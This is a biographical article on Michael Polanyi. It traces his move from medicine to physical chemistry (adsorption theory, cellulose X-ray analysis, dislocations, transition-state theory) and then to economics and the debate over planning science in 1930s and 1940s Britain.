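# Michael Polanyi: from physician and chemist to philosopher

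## Medicine and first chemistry in Budapest and Karlsruhe, 1891–1920

Michael Polanyi (1891–1976) was a Hungarian-born scientist and philosopher. He trained as a doctor, made his name in physical chemistry (the study of chemical substances and reactions by the methods of physics), and in 1948 gave up his chemistry chair at Manchester to write about society and knowledge. People now read him mostly for his philosophy. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he drew on decades of laboratory work to argue that scientists depend on skills and convictions they cannot fully put into words. The historian Mary Jo Nye, in *Michael Polanyi (1891-1976)*, ranks him among the most novel philosophers of science of the twentieth century and notes that he used his own chemical research as evidence. One of his examples was a theory of how gases cling to solids, which he worked out mostly while he was a sick army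 doctor during the First World War. Einstein dismissed the theory in person a few years later.

Polanyi's father, Mihály Pollacsek, built railways profitably until three months of rain washed away a line he was laying towards Poland. He paid his labourers and creditors in full and went bankrupt. *Polányi Mihály élete* (Wigner and Hodgkin, 2002), the Hungarian version of their Royal Society memoir, dates the bankruptcy to 1899, while *At the Wheel of the World* (Scott, 1997) dates it to 1900. Pollacsek died in 1905. Michael, still at school, tutored richer boys to help pay his way, while his mother, Cecile, went on running a salon for Budapest's radical writers and artists. The loss of the family's money probably explains why he became a doctor. According to *A személyes életív tapasztalatai mint tudománytörténeti példák Polányi Mihály filozófiájában* (Kmeczkó, 2022), he entered the medical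 faculty in September 1908 because his mother wanted him to have a profession that paid.

That same year radical students founded the Galileo Circle, with Michael's brother Karl as its first president. Its members wanted to apply scientific thinking to nearly everything, including society. Michael sat on its natural-science committee and gave talks on physics and chemistry, but he was sceptical of the socialism around him. Wigner and Hodgkin quote the writer Pál Ignotus, who remarked that among these black sheep Polanyi scandalised people by looking almost white. He was also dissatisfied with democracy. In February 1919, weeks before the communists took power, he published a short article urging educated people to discredit politics altogether and to rebuild the community on an exact sociology that did not yet exist. The article is startling beside his later philosophy, as Kmeczkó notes.

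### From medicine to the third law

In his second semester Polanyi began working in the laboratory of Ferenc Tangl, a physiologist who thought that the study of disease should rest on physics and chemistry. He published his first paper in 1910, when he was nineteen, on the chemical composition of the fluid that collects in the brain in hydrocephalus. He later published another on changes in blood serum during starvation. Scott concludes from the early medical papers that the physical and chemical methods interested Polanyi more than the diseases did.

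Physical chemistry was still a young subject, and Karlsruhe in Germany was one of the few places that taught it well. Polanyi went there for the summer term of 1912. Ignác Pfeifer, a Budapest professor, had found him a wealthy student to tutor in return for room and board. At Karlsruhe he studied under Georg Bredig and became absorbed in the third law of thermodynamics, also known as Nernst's theorem. Under this law, the entropy of a substance (roughly, the disorder of its molecules) falls towards zero as the substance cools towards absolute zero.

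Polanyi proposed that entropy should vanish as pressure rises without limit, just as it does when a substance is cooled towards absolute zero. Wigner and Hodgkin explain why in quantum terms. The chance of exciting a vibration of frequency ν at absolute temperature T varies as e^(−hν/kT), where h is Planck's constant and k is Boltzmann's. Cooling lowers T, while compression pushes the atoms together and raises ν. Either change brings the exponential closer to zero, so the vibrations die out.

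Bredig did not feel competent to judge the work and sent it to Einstein, who replied on 30 January 1913 that the papers of "your Herr Polanyi" pleased him very much. Einstein had checked the argument and found it sound, though he wished it had been shorter, according to Holton's *Michael Polanyi and the History of Science* (1992). Polanyi later said that he "was created a scientist" at that moment.

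Nothing came of the result. Even the highest pressure a laboratory can produce changes entropy less than a very slight cooling does, and nobody responded when the papers appeared in 1913. Polanyi then tried to find a new derivation of Nernst's theorem and wrote to Nernst, who answered unpleasantly that he saw no need for one. Einstein was kinder and helped him with the mathematics of limits. Scott counts only six letters between Einstein and Polanyi from November 1914 to July 1915 and seven more over the next two decades, and found no real exchange on philosophical questions.

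### War, two doctorates and departure

After a full year at Karlsruhe, Polanyi came home in June 1914 and volunteered as an army doctor when war broke out. The army posted him to a hospital in Zombor, where he saw disease kill more men than gunfire. By October he had caught diphtheria. A chronic illness of the kidneys or bladder followed, and he spent much of the time until his discharge in August 1917 on leave or light duty in Budapest. This gave him time for chemistry, and he worked on five papers in his hospital bed, including one on adsorption, the gathering of gas molecules on the surface of a solid. The adsorption paper appeared in German in February 1916. He translated it into Hungarian and offered it to the University of Budapest as a doctoral thesis.

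One of Polanyi's examiners, a theoretical physicist, told him that a result in the thesis looked right but its derivation was wrong. Polanyi agreed, and explained that he had drawn the conclusion first and tidied up the derivation afterwards. Kmeczkó takes the story from an autobiographical sketch of 1966, and it fits well with the philosophy of discovery that Polanyi held by then.

Biographers give different years for both of Polanyi's degrees, mostly because they count different events. Kmeczkó writes that he completed his medical studies in May 1913 and received the title of doctor in April 1914. Polanyi himself used both years. Palló (1992), in *Michael Polanyi's First Schools in Science*, quotes him telling a newspaper in the 1920s that he became a doctor in 1913, while Gabor (1997), in *Az alma matertol kapott utravalo*, quotes the 1966 sketch, which says he finished in 1914. The dates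 for the chemistry doctorate vary for the same reason. The thesis dates from 1917, but Scott found that the oral examination took place in September 1918 and that the university granted the degree only in July 1919. Two dates remain unsettled. Scott dates the medical degree to April 1913, which matches neither event, and in their dictionary entries, both titled *Polányi, Mihály (Michael)*, Nye gives the birthday as 11 March and Szabadváry gives it as 12 March.

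Accounts of his government service conflict. According to Scott, Polanyi took a post in the Ministry of Health after a liberal republic replaced the monarchy in the autumn of 1918, and drafted the bill on demobilising the army. But Kmeczkó points out that Hungary had no separate health ministry at the time. One historian places Polanyi in the medical department of the war ministry, on the staff of the official in charge of demobilisation. Another, Szabolcs Mózsa, found no record of any appointment and considers the post a fiction. It seems likely that Polanyi did some work of this kind, since he appears in a study of somebody else's career, but the title is doubtful.

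Under the communist regime of 1919, Polanyi taught physics at the university as assistant to the chemist George de Hevesy. He was the only member of staff who refused to volunteer for the Red Army, but the university still dismissed him after the regime fell. The new right-wing government was introducing antisemitic laws, and in December 1919 he left for Karlsruhe, taking some unfinished work on reaction rates. By September 1920 he had a research post in Berlin.

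### The potential theory of adsorption

Chemists describe adsorption with an isotherm, a curve showing how much gas a solid holds at each pressure when the temperature is fixed. In 1914 nobody could calculate an isotherm from first principles, because nobody knew what force held the gas to the solid. Polanyi instead used thermodynamics to calculate the isotherms at other temperatures from one that had been measured.

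While ill, Polanyi came across an article by Arnold Eucken, printed directly after one of Polanyi's own. In it, Eucken suggested that a force from the surface compresses the gas, and he already used the term "adsorption potential". Polanyi had also learned from Nernst's textbook about the Swedish chemist Lagergren, who thought that adsorbed gas lies several layers deep. In *Polányi kontra Einstein*, Palló traces Polanyi's theory to these two sources and his training in thermodynamics.

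The theory assumes that the solid attracts gas molecules, strongly close to the surface and more weakly further out. The adsorption potential, ε, measures the attraction at any point as the work it does in bringing one mole of gas there from far away. A material like charcoal is too rough and porous for ε to be mapped against distance, so Polanyi related it to volume instead. For each value of ε, φ is the volume of the space near the surface where the potential is at least that strong. The relation ε = f(φ) then describes a particular gas on a particular solid.

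Next he assumed that this relation does not change with temperature, and that gas already adsorbed does not weaken the surface's attraction on arriving molecules. He also assumed that adsorbed gas has the same pressure as free gas at the same density and temperature. Under these assumptions, the attraction compresses the gas more strongly closer to the surface, and the gas condenses where the compression is strong enough.

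The usual formula needs two further simplifications: that the vapour behaves as an ideal gas, and that the adsorbed layer is like the ordinary liquid, with the same density. Let p be the pressure of the surrounding gas and p0 the pressure at which it would condense anyway at that temperature. Compressing one mole of an ideal vapour from p to p0 takes work equal to RT ln(p0/p), where R is the gas constant. At the outer edge of the liquid layer the attraction supplies exactly that much, so

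ε = RT ln(p0/p).

Each point on a measured isotherm now gives a value of ε, from the pressure, and a value of φ, from the amount adsorbed converted to a volume of liquid. Plotting these pairs produces the curve f(φ). Applying the same formula in reverse converts the curve into an isotherm for any other temperature at which the assumptions hold.

As an invented example, suppose that a certain volume of the pore space in some charcoal fills at 300 K when p/p0 is 0.10. Then ε is 8.314 × 300 × ln 10, or about 5,740 joules per mole. At 250 K the same volume has the same ε, so ln(p0/p) increases by a factor of 300/250 to 2.76, and p/p0 falls to about 0.063. The actual pressure falls by a much larger factor, because p0 also falls steeply as the vapour cools.

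In his 1916 paper Polanyi tried the method on measurements by the chemist Titoff of how much carbon dioxide charcoal takes up at three temperatures. Wigner and Hodgkin call the agreement satisfactory. It was a fair test, because the curve from one temperature left nothing to adjust at the others. But it tested only whether the potential stays constant with temperature, not what the attraction was, and the theory failed on the latter point.

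### Rejection and rescue

Irving Langmuir, a chemist at General Electric in the United States, had been developing a rival theory since 1916 without knowing of Polanyi's. He pictured molecules continually landing on the surface and leaving it. They land at a rate proportional to the pressure P and to the bare fraction of the surface, and leave at a rate proportional to the covered fraction, θ. Setting the two rates equal gives

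θ = αP / (1 + αP),

where α is a constant found by experiment. Langmuir allowed only a single layer of molecules, which do not interact with one another, and he put the attraction down to the electrical forces that physicists of the day recognised. Polanyi had many layers, interacting molecules and a force he could not name. He also had no equation for the isotherm, whereas Langmuir's fitted on one line.

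Polanyi presented the theory at a meeting in Halle in April 1920 and impressed Fritz Haber, the Nobel laureate who ran the physical chemistry institute in Berlin. In 1921 he presented it in full at Haber's seminar, to which Haber had invited Einstein, and both men rejected it. Physicists then knew of two kinds of force that might hold a gas to a solid. Valence forces, which bind atoms into molecules, would be used up by the first layer of gas. Electrical attraction seemed too weak to compress a gas into several layers, and the first layer would in any case screen the next layer from it. Haber and Einstein also told Polanyi, correctly, that he was ignorant of recent work on the forces between molecules.

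Hermann Mark, one of the adsorption chemists in the room, recalled that he and his colleagues were quite satisfied with Polanyi's account, since they used classical thermodynamics in the same way. Palló emphasizes that the specialists did not object to the theory, and that the objections came from two eminent men who did no research on adsorption. Their eminence mattered most for a newcomer looking for a career. Polanyi later said that he had barely survived the occasion professionally, and he owed his survival largely to his X-ray work on fibres and crystals.

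Polanyi kept looking for evidence through the 1920s, with mixed results. In 1930 Fritz London, a physicist who attended the seminars at Haber's institute, used quantum mechanics to calculate a weak attraction between particles with no electrical charge or polarity, such as noble gas atoms. He called it the dispersion force. Polanyi saw that this was the force his theory had lacked, because other adsorbed molecules do not screen it and it reaches far enough to hold more than one layer. He and London published the argument together that year.

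Polanyi thought he had won the fifteen-year dispute, but by then only specialists cared about adsorption, and Langmuir's account was the standard one. Langmuir received the Nobel Prize in 1932 and argued against multiple layers in his lecture without mentioning Polanyi. Polanyi told a friend that his own theory was perfectly true but not accepted, while Langmuir's was false but very famous, and that Langmuir was better off. This was too hard on Langmuir, because chemists now distinguish chemical adsorption, in which strong bonds hold a layer of the kind he described, from physical adsorption, in which weaker forces can build up several layers. Polanyi's approach survives in the theory of physical adsorption.

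In a 1963 essay for *Science*, Polanyi admitted that he would never have conceived the theory, let alone fought for it, had he known the physics of the day, and he considered his ignorance lucky. His son, the chemist John Polanyi, was harsher in *Michael Polanyi, The Scientist*, calling the decades of rejection "the price of amateurism". Polanyi also wrote that his faith in the theory had stayed intact throughout. Wigner, his student in the 1920s, remembered astonishing him with experimental results that favoured multiple layers.

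Einstein and Haber had been wrong, but Polanyi argued in the essay that the resistance to his theory had been necessary as well as mistaken. He thought research cannot advance steadily unless scientists hold a shared view of how things are and reject what conflicts with it. As Kmeczkó explains Polanyi's position, the line between science and everything else would blur without such an orthodoxy, and people could pronounce on scientific questions without having learned the tradition behind them. Polanyi knew this orthodoxy could do harm, since as a professor at Manchester he had been unable to teach his own theory, though he was certain it was right. The greatest risk he saw was that scientists would reject a sound new idea, as they had rejected his, because nobody could yet explain it in terms they accepted, and he proposed no remedy for this.

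## Chemical research in Berlin and Manchester, 1920–1948

Polanyi arrived in Berlin in the autumn of 1920 to work at the new Kaiser Wilhelm Institute of Fibre Chemistry, one of a group of German research institutes outside the universities. When he paid customary calls on the neighbouring directors, Haber, who had seen his speculative papers on reaction rates, sternly told him that reaction velocity was "a world problem" and that he should "cook a piece of meat", meaning that he should first prove himself as a craftsman. Polanyi tells this story in *My Time with X-rays and Crystals*, a 1962 memoir he wrote from memory, without his own papers to hand, so its account of who thought of what should be read with some caution.

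### The X-ray pattern of cellulose

Reginald Herzog, the director of the fibre institute, gave Polanyi a problem to solve almost at once. Herzog and his assistant Jancke had sent a beam of X-rays through a bundle of ramie, a plant fibre made largely of cellulose, at right angles to the fibres. They could not explain the symmetrical sets of four dots that appeared on the film. Polanyi had heard little about X-ray diffraction, the scattering of X-rays by the regular rows of atoms in a crystal, but he learned the theory in a few days. He concluded that the fibre contains many small crystals, each with one axis parallel to the fibre but rotated at random around it.

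Wigner and Hodgkin explain that this partial order makes a fibre more informative than a powder. The crystals in a powder point in every direction, so each set of atomic planes produces a whole ring on the film, and a ring gives only one number, its angle from the beam. A fibre produces separate dots, each of which gives two numbers. One can work out the rings from the dots, but not the reverse.

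Polanyi next found that the dots lay on a series of hyperbolas, which crystallographers call layer lines. Suppose that the pattern of atoms repeats at a distance I along the fibre. Waves that leave two neighbouring repeats at an angle μ above the plane of the incoming beam differ in path by I sin μ. They reinforce each other only when this difference is a whole number n of wavelengths λ, so

I sin μ = nλ.

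All the directions at one angle μ form a cone around the fibre, and a flat film cuts the cone in a hyperbola. For X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 Å (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre) and a repeat of 10.3 Å, the first line lies at about 8.6° and the second at about 17.4°. Polanyi did the reverse calculation, finding the repeat from the angles.

Polanyi then worked out the unit cell of cellulose, the small block that repeats to form the crystal. It had room for only four hexoses, the sugar units that make up cellulose. This fitted two structures. The sugars could be linked in single file in one giant straight molecule, or they could form separate molecules of two sugars each. The small cell did not rule out the giant molecule, because a chain can run through one cell after another.

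When Polanyi presented this at Haber's colloquium, the chemists protested from all sides. He had told them that the molecular weight of cellulose might be either infinitely large or absurdly small, and he enjoyed their confusion. He later thought he should have spent the time showing that only the chain agreed with the known chemistry of cellulose. Nye gives more weight to the opposition. In her account, Polanyi proposed a long chain in 1921, and his group dropped it when Berlin chemists insisted that cellulose was a cluster of small molecules with weaker forces between them. Polanyi blamed himself, saying he lacked the chemical sense to choose and had not seen that the question mattered. Two dots in the pattern were also slightly out of place, which weakened his confidence in the whole argument. Forty years later he still could not explain them, but he was glad he had not thrown out the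 analysis because of them.

He made the same mistake with silk. He found that the unit cell of its main protein had room for only two kinds of amino acid, glycine and alanine, although chemists had obtained others by breaking the protein down. Unsure what to make of this, he passed the problem "half-baked" to a doctoral student.

The method was more successful than the conclusions. A single crystal rotated in the X-ray beam produces layer lines, as a fibre does, and Polanyi developed this into a general technique with Hermann Mark and Karl Weissenberg, the group's mathematician. Mark and Polanyi used it in 1923 to find the structure of white tin. A Dutch visitor, van Arkel, told them that their structure was wrong and that he had found a different one. After hours of argument, they discovered that the two structures were identical and that van Arkel had drawn his axes at 45 degrees to theirs.

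### Why crystals are weak

By then Polanyi was most interested in the strength of solids. He calculated from the structure of rock salt that a crystal should be thousands of times more resistant to breaking or bending than it is. Wigner and Hodgkin say, more modestly, that the real breaking strength is less than a hundredth of what a simple theory would give.

His first explanation was probably wrong. Breaking a crystal creates new surface, which takes energy, and he calculated that this energy would have to come from energy stored in the stressed crystal up to two or three millimetres on either side of the break. He suggested that the crystal was one giant molecule, in which energy could travel that far by quantum jumps. If so, crystals shorter than a few millimetres should be stronger, because they would hold less stored energy. He tested this and got no clear result.

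While testing it, he came across cold working, the hardening of a material by deforming it without heat. He filed the sides of rock-salt crystals and pulled tungsten crystals through a die, and both became stronger. This seemed to refute the rival theory, which drew on A. A. Griffith's experiments with quartz threads and held that cracks and other flaws made crystals weak. If that were so, damaging the crystals should have weakened them further. Polanyi presented the results to a meeting of German chemists in September 1921, and the audience was uneasy.

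To study bending properly, the group needed metal wires that were each a single crystal. The metallurgist Czochralski had invented a way of drawing such wires from molten metal, but in Berlin the metal came out in lumps until Mark covered the melt with a sheet of mica and drew the wire through a hole in the mica. Mark, Polanyi and Erich Schmid then showed that zinc crystals deform as layers of atoms slip over one another along particular planes. A few months later, G. I. Taylor and Constance Elam in England published a similar analysis of aluminium. Schmid later established that slip begins when the stress along the slip plane reaches a fixed value. Schmid, Polanyi and the physicist Walther Meissner also found that crystals still slip at one degree above absolute zero, where glassy solids are perfectly rigid.

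None of this explained why slip was so easy. In a perfect crystal, a whole layer of atoms would have to move over the next at once. A dislocation is a line defect where the rows of atoms on one side of the slip plane do not match those on the other. It lets the layer move in stages. Only the atoms near the line shift, and then the next ones, so the line travels through the crystal and leaves the upper layer one atomic spacing further along. People move a heavy carpet in much the same way, by pushing a ruck across it. The theory also explains why cold working hardens a metal, since deformation can create so many dislocations that they obstruct one another.

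Polanyi had missed a clue to this in 1924. He and W. Ewald found that bending a rock-salt crystal hardens it against further bending in the same direction but makes it easier to bend back. Deformation could therefore weaken a crystal, but Polanyi was too attached to the opposite idea to notice. He realised his oversight only when he read an essay that Schmid wrote for Polanyi's seventieth birthday.

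According to his memoir, Polanyi gave a full account of the dislocation theory in April 1932, in a lecture at the physicist Abram Joffé's institute in Leningrad. Back in Berlin, he learned that Egon Orowan had reached a similar idea in a thesis he was about to submit. Orowan urged him to publish without waiting, but Polanyi held his paper back until they could both publish. Their papers appeared in 1934, as did one by Taylor, who had reached the idea independently. Polanyi took the coincidence as evidence that discoveries become available when a field is ready for them.

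### Flames and energy maps

In the autumn of 1923 Polanyi moved to Haber's own institute, where he led a department and resumed his work on reaction rates. He had pointed out in 1920 that the existing theories could not be right. A reaction and its reverse must go at the same speed at equilibrium, but the calculated rates did not give the equilibrium that thermodynamics requires. He and Wigner solved this in 1925 for the simplest case, in which two particles join into one molecule or a molecule falls apart. They assumed that a molecule with a short lifetime has no exact energy and that the spread in its energy, multiplied by its lifetime, equals Planck's constant. Heisenberg published the uncertainty principle two years later. Polanyi needed a good deal of persuading to put his name on the paper because he thought the work was mostly Wigner's.

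Most of the laboratory work went into measuring fast reactions. Polanyi wanted to fire two beams of atoms or molecules across each other and count how many reacted, but the equipment of the 1920s was not good enough. With Hans Beutler and Stefan von Bogdandy he used a glowing tube instead, building on experiments in which Haber had burned sodium vapour in chlorine at very low pressure, producing what chemists call highly dilute flames.

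The tube was about a metre long and three centimetres wide. The two gases entered at opposite ends and met near the middle, where the reaction gave off light or left a solid deposit on the glass. The gases use each other up within a short stretch of tube if nearly every collision leads to a reaction, but mix much further if only one in thousands does. The group could therefore use the length of the reaction zone and the known speed of diffusion to estimate how many collisions an atom underwent before it reacted. The group and its successors used versions of this method to measure about a hundred reactions, some a million times faster than others. Most were between an alkali metal and a compound containing a halogen such as chlorine.

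Chemists usually explain such differences by the activation energy, Ea, the energy that colliding molecules need in order to react. The rate varies roughly as e^(−Ea/RT), so small changes in Ea have a large effect on it. At 300 K, a difference of about 34 kilojoules per mole changes the rate a millionfold. But measuring an activation energy does not explain why it is high for one reaction and low for another.

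Henry Eyring, a young American chemist, came to work with Polanyi in 1929, and they used quantum mechanics to study the question. They chose the simplest exchange, in which a hydrogen atom meets a hydrogen molecule, takes one of its atoms and sets the other free. When the three atoms lie in a straight line, two distances describe every arrangement, and one can plot the energy as height on a map, called a potential energy surface. The starting molecule lies in one valley and the new molecule in another, with a ridge between them. The easiest route crosses the ridge at its lowest pass, and the height of the pass above the first valley is the activation energy, apart from small corrections.

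The heights came from an approximate formula by London:

E = Q − √(½[(J1 − J2)² + (J2 − J3)² + (J3 − J1)²]).

Q is the total electrostatic energy of the three pairs of atoms. J1, J2 and J3 are their exchange energies, a quantum effect that supplies most of the bond's strength. When the third atom is far away, two of the J terms vanish and the formula gives the energy of an ordinary molecule. As the third atom approaches, the terms partly cancel, and the barrier arises because the old bond weakens before the new one is fully formed.

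Eyring and Polanyi could not calculate all these energies accurately, so they took some from measurements of the light that molecules absorb and emit. They called the method semi-empirical, and in 1931 they published the first potential energy surface for a chemical reaction. Picturing a reaction as a path over a pass helped explain energy barriers in general, but mixing theory and experiment in the figures later caused them trouble.

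### From Berlin to Manchester

The University of Manchester first approached Polanyi about its chair of physical chemistry in early 1932. Frank's *Cohorting, Networking, Bonding* follows the negotiations through Polanyi's letters. Polanyi told Arthur Lapworth, a chemistry professor there, that he did not want to leave a community in difficulty after sharing its good times. But he listed what he would need if he came: a new laboratory of eight to ten rooms costing £20,000 to £25,000, apparatus worth another £10,000, and eight to ten collaborators. Manchester planned the building, and in mid-December it formally offered him the chair at £1,500 a year, when the average Cambridge professor earned about £1,200.

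Polanyi turned down the Manchester chair in mid-January 1933, saying that he was unwilling to settle there for good and that the climate was poor. Two weeks later Hitler became chancellor. Polanyi thought at first that his war service would protect him from antisemitic laws, but within weeks he wrote that he would take the chair on any terms the university considered fair. The terms were worse by then. Manchester had since invited an organic chemist and could offer Polanyi only £1,250, with no new laboratory for at least two or three years. The letter telling him so is dated 7 April 1933, the day the German government issued its law removing Jews from the civil service, so he had evidently decided to go before the law appeared. He asked to retire from the institute on 21 April and moved to Manchester later that year.

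Wigner and Hodgkin add that he first tried to organise a protest. They write that in November 1932 he invited ten leading scientists, including Planck and Schrödinger, to a private meeting and proposed that they act together against the dismissal of Jewish colleagues. Everyone agreed, but little came of it, so he resigned. The date is hard to accept because the mass dismissals began only in April 1933, and in January 1933 he was still refusing Manchester, partly because of the weather. The spring of 1933 would fit the order of events better, though this is only an inference.

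### The transition state and the barrier rule

The move to England barely reduced Polanyi's output. Between 1933 and 1936 he published 37 papers on reaction rates, 29 of them with co-authors. Juro Horiuti, a Japanese chemist who had joined him in Berlin, followed him to England, and they used heavy hydrogen to trace how hydrogen reacts on metal surfaces. Chemists still use their account of how hydrogen atoms add, one at a time, to a carbon double bond on a metal surface.

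Polanyi's most important work in Manchester continued what he had begun with Eyring. A potential energy surface shows the height of a reaction's energy barrier, but predicting the reaction's rate also requires knowing how often molecules cross that barrier. Wigner and Hans Pelzer first calculated this in 1932, using the 1931 surface. In 1935 Polanyi and Meredith Gwynne Evans turned the calculation into a general theory in Manchester, and Eyring did the same in Princeton. Polanyi called the arrangement of atoms at the top of the barrier the transition state, while Eyring called it the activated complex.

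Both versions treat the transition state as if it were in equilibrium with the starting substances, so that statistical mechanics gives the number of molecules at the pass at any moment. Each then crosses with a frequency of kT/h, about six million million times a second at 300 K, and the theory assumes that none turns back. The rate constant is therefore

rate constant = (kT/h) K*,

where K* is the equilibrium constant between the starting substances and the transition state. A high barrier makes K* small. So does a transition state that the atoms can reach only in a very particular arrangement, and this explains why two reactions with equal barriers can go at different speeds.

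Polanyi also found a shortcut for reactions too complicated to map. He began the work with Richard Ogg, an American visitor, in 1934 and extended it with Evans. Within a family of similar reactions, those that release more heat tend to go faster, and the activation energy follows the rule

Ea = E0 + αΔH.

Here ΔH is the heat of reaction, which is negative when the reaction gives off heat, E0 is a constant for the family, and α is a fraction between 0 and 1.

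The rule follows from a simple drawing in which one line rises as the old bond stretches, another falls as the new bond forms, and the point where they cross represents the barrier. Making the product more stable lowers the whole second line, which lowers the crossing point by a smaller amount. If the two lines are equally steep, the crossing point moves down half as much as the line, and α is 0.5. A reaction that releases 20 kJ/mol more heat than another in its family then has a barrier 10 kJ/mol lower, and at 300 K it goes about 55 times faster. The rule holds only while the lines keep their shape, so it is a poor guide for comparing reactions of different kinds.

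Critics attacked the semi-empirical method for the next thirty years, objecting to its approximations and doubting that transition states existed, as Nye recounts in *Polányi, Mihály (Michael)*. The first complaint was fair, because a calculation that uses measured energies is not a derivation from quantum mechanics. Polanyi replied that the transition state was real, and that a theory was worth having if it gave a reasonable picture of how a reaction happens. By the late 1950s computers had made energy surfaces easy to calculate, and in the 1960s chemists could cross beams of molecules, as he had hoped to do in the 1920s. The results supported the theory's principles, though not all of its early numbers. His son John was among the chemists who confirmed the transition state, and shared the 1986 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on how reactions proceed.

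### The Manchester laboratory

Polanyi's rooms at Manchester were poor. Brian Gowenlock, who began research under him in 1946, describes them in letters published in *Michael Polanyi's Manchester Years* (Gowenlock and Frank 2002). The physical chemistry laboratories dated from 1873. Gowenlock worked in a converted mathematics classroom, and some of these rooms had no fume cupboards. Polanyi joked that the floor was so unsteady that his staff read their instruments standing first on one foot and then on the other, and took the average. He had asked for a new building in 1932, but Gowenlock could not remember anyone mentioning it.

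Polanyi never headed the chemistry department, though he ran a large research school within it. Lecturers who had started under him in 1933 supervised the students from day to day. Jones, in *Michael Polanyi*, recalls that in the 1940s Polanyi's name rarely appeared on the papers of the groups he had set up, as he gave increasing attention to economics and society. One research student suggested thanking him in a thesis for "quantized interest and advice".

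The war slowed his chemistry further. Wigner and Hodgkin say that he doubted an atomic bomb was feasible when he first heard of the idea, which probably kept him out of that research. He was publishing less and less physical science by the time he became a fellow of the Royal Society, which the Society's *Michael Polanyi* dates to 16 March 1944. He gave up the chemistry chair in 1948.

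## Economics, freedom in science and the 1948 chair in social studies

Polanyi had been turning from chemistry towards economics and politics for about twenty years by the time he gave up his chair. In the early 1920s German prices rose so fast that his assistants in Berlin and their wives bought food together, and mass unemployment followed at the end of the decade. According to Scott, he became convinced that recurring slumps drove people towards revolutionary politics. He asked what causes depressions and how they can be prevented, and whether a planned economy works any better. He considered these questions technical rather than moral.

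Polanyi started with the planned economy. In 1928 he attended an economics seminar with the physicist Leo Szilard and the mathematician John von Neumann, hoping "to understand the Russian phenomenon" (quoted in Nye, *Scientific Practice and Politics*). He visited the Soviet Union four times between 1928 and 1935, and concluded in *USSR Economics* (1935) that planning was not working there.

At Easter 1935 Polanyi went to Moscow to give a paper and met Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Soviet theorist. Bukharin told him that Marxists rejected the "bourgeois" idea that scientists work out of a pure love of truth. As Polanyi later remembered it, Bukharin expected that scientists under socialism would turn, without being forced, to the problems of the current Five-Year Plan, the state's programme for the economy.

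Stalin supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected Mendel's genetics and promised quick improvements in crops, against the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. Polanyi later said he decided to write about science because Vavilov had failed to convince his accusers.

### Money in circulation

Polanyi blamed the appeal of planning partly on ignorance of how markets work. In a 1936 lecture, *Visual Presentation of Social Matters*, he argued that ordinary citizens misunderstood the modern market, and he wanted to explain it to them with moving diagrams. A first film appeared in 1938. The second version, *Unemployment and Money* (1940), ran forty minutes, and the Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for it.

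The film follows money as it circulates through the economy. Polanyi largely accepted the economist John Maynard Keynes's account of slumps. When people save more than businesses want to invest, spending falls. Firms then sell less and lay off workers, who spend less in turn. Many Keynesians wanted the state to make up the lost spending with public works. Polanyi wanted it to cut taxes and run a deficit instead (Bíró 2020, *Economics on Screen*).

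Suppose a government spends £1,000 million a year and cuts its taxes to £900 million. It creates money to cover the gap, so it pays no interest on a loan. Taxpayers keep the other £100 million and decide what to buy with it. No official has to choose which town gets a new road, so nobody has a reason to bribe one. Polanyi called this policy neutral because he thought it favoured no group over another.

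Polanyi's proposal to add money to the economy through tax cuts is less neutral than he hoped. Someone has to choose which tax to cut, and people too poor to pay that tax gain nothing directly. The government also has to know when to stop, because extra money mostly raises prices once nearly everyone has work.

Bíró finds this policy in the film, but Scott says that the link between deficits and unemployment never got into the script. Polanyi did set out the link in *Full Employment and Free Trade* (1945), and he used it to explain why the Soviet Union had no unemployment. According to a review of the book in *The New English Weekly*, he attributed this to the Soviet budget deficit, which had created jobs more by luck than judgement, rather than to the state's direction of labour.

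One newspaper called the first film the art of "a new Walt Disney". The economics lecturer who reviewed the second for Documentary News Letter (1940) admired the animation but found the constant return to the same diagram monotonous. At least nine tutors tried it in adult classes in 1941 and 1942. One waited forty-five minutes for a technician to focus the picture, and another objected that the soundtrack kept her silent in her own class. The book got good reviews, but economists soon forgot it. Roberts and Van Cott have since called it an under-appreciated gem that showed the importance of money twenty years before the monetarists did. Polanyi told his sister that he wanted at least to have had his say, so that nobody could reproach him if the world went down in the next economic collapse.

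### The case for planning science

Bukharin had also led Soviet delegates to a congress on the history of science in London in 1931. *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951* (Jacobs, 1997) describes how the delegates' ideas encouraged a British movement for planned science, with the crystallographer J. D. Bernal among its leaders. Its members denied that pure and applied science were really separate. They argued that much research already met practical needs and that all of it should. They concluded that scientists should stop claiming a special freedom and work for a government that would direct research to benefit society.

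Bernal made the fullest case for planning science in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He argued that Britain spent too little on research and organised it badly, and that industry and the armed forces already steered much of it towards profit and war. On this view, British research was already planned to some extent, but the public had no say in the planning.

Patrick Blackett, who became professor of physics at Manchester in 1937, had argued in the mid-1930s that a declining capitalism would restrict production and so have little use for new science, while a socialist economy planned for higher output could use everything scientists had to offer. From 1935 he also saw directed research at first hand as a member of the government committee that promoted radar, where officials named an urgent need and scientists met it.

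Blackett and Polanyi were nevertheless close friends. Nye quotes a Manchester colleague who noticed that Blackett, who championed planning in theory, had "a genius for improvisation", while Polanyi, who criticised planning, was meticulous and cautious in everything he did.

Polanyi answered the planners in essays that he collected in *The Contempt of Freedom* (1940). He argued mainly that central planning in science and industry destroys the independent judgement on which both depend. Around the same time he and the zoologist John Baker helped to found the Society for Freedom in Science, which defended scientists' right to choose their own problems. The planners' side was larger. In January 1943 the Association of Scientific Workers, to which Blackett belonged, held a meeting that filled a big London hall and resolved that scientists should no longer pursue research as an end in itself.

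Lysenko's rise was powerful evidence for Polanyi, but it did not settle his argument with the British planners. The Soviet state chose biologists' conclusions as well as their subjects, while the planners wanted only to choose subjects, for example by telling biologists to work on wheat. Polanyi needed to show that even this limited control would do harm.

### The jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi's 1941 essay "The Growth of Thought in Society" distinguishes two ways in which order can arise. Someone can impose it, as an officer does when placing soldiers on parade one by one, or it can arise through mutual adjustment, as when particles of water settle in a jug by pushing against one another and the glass. Polanyi thought that planning was usually better for small groups, but that large numbers could be ordered only by mutual adjustment. By 1948 he was calling the result "spontaneous order". Jacobs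 points out that scholars usually credit the economist Friedrich Hayek with this term, although Hayek first used it in 1960.

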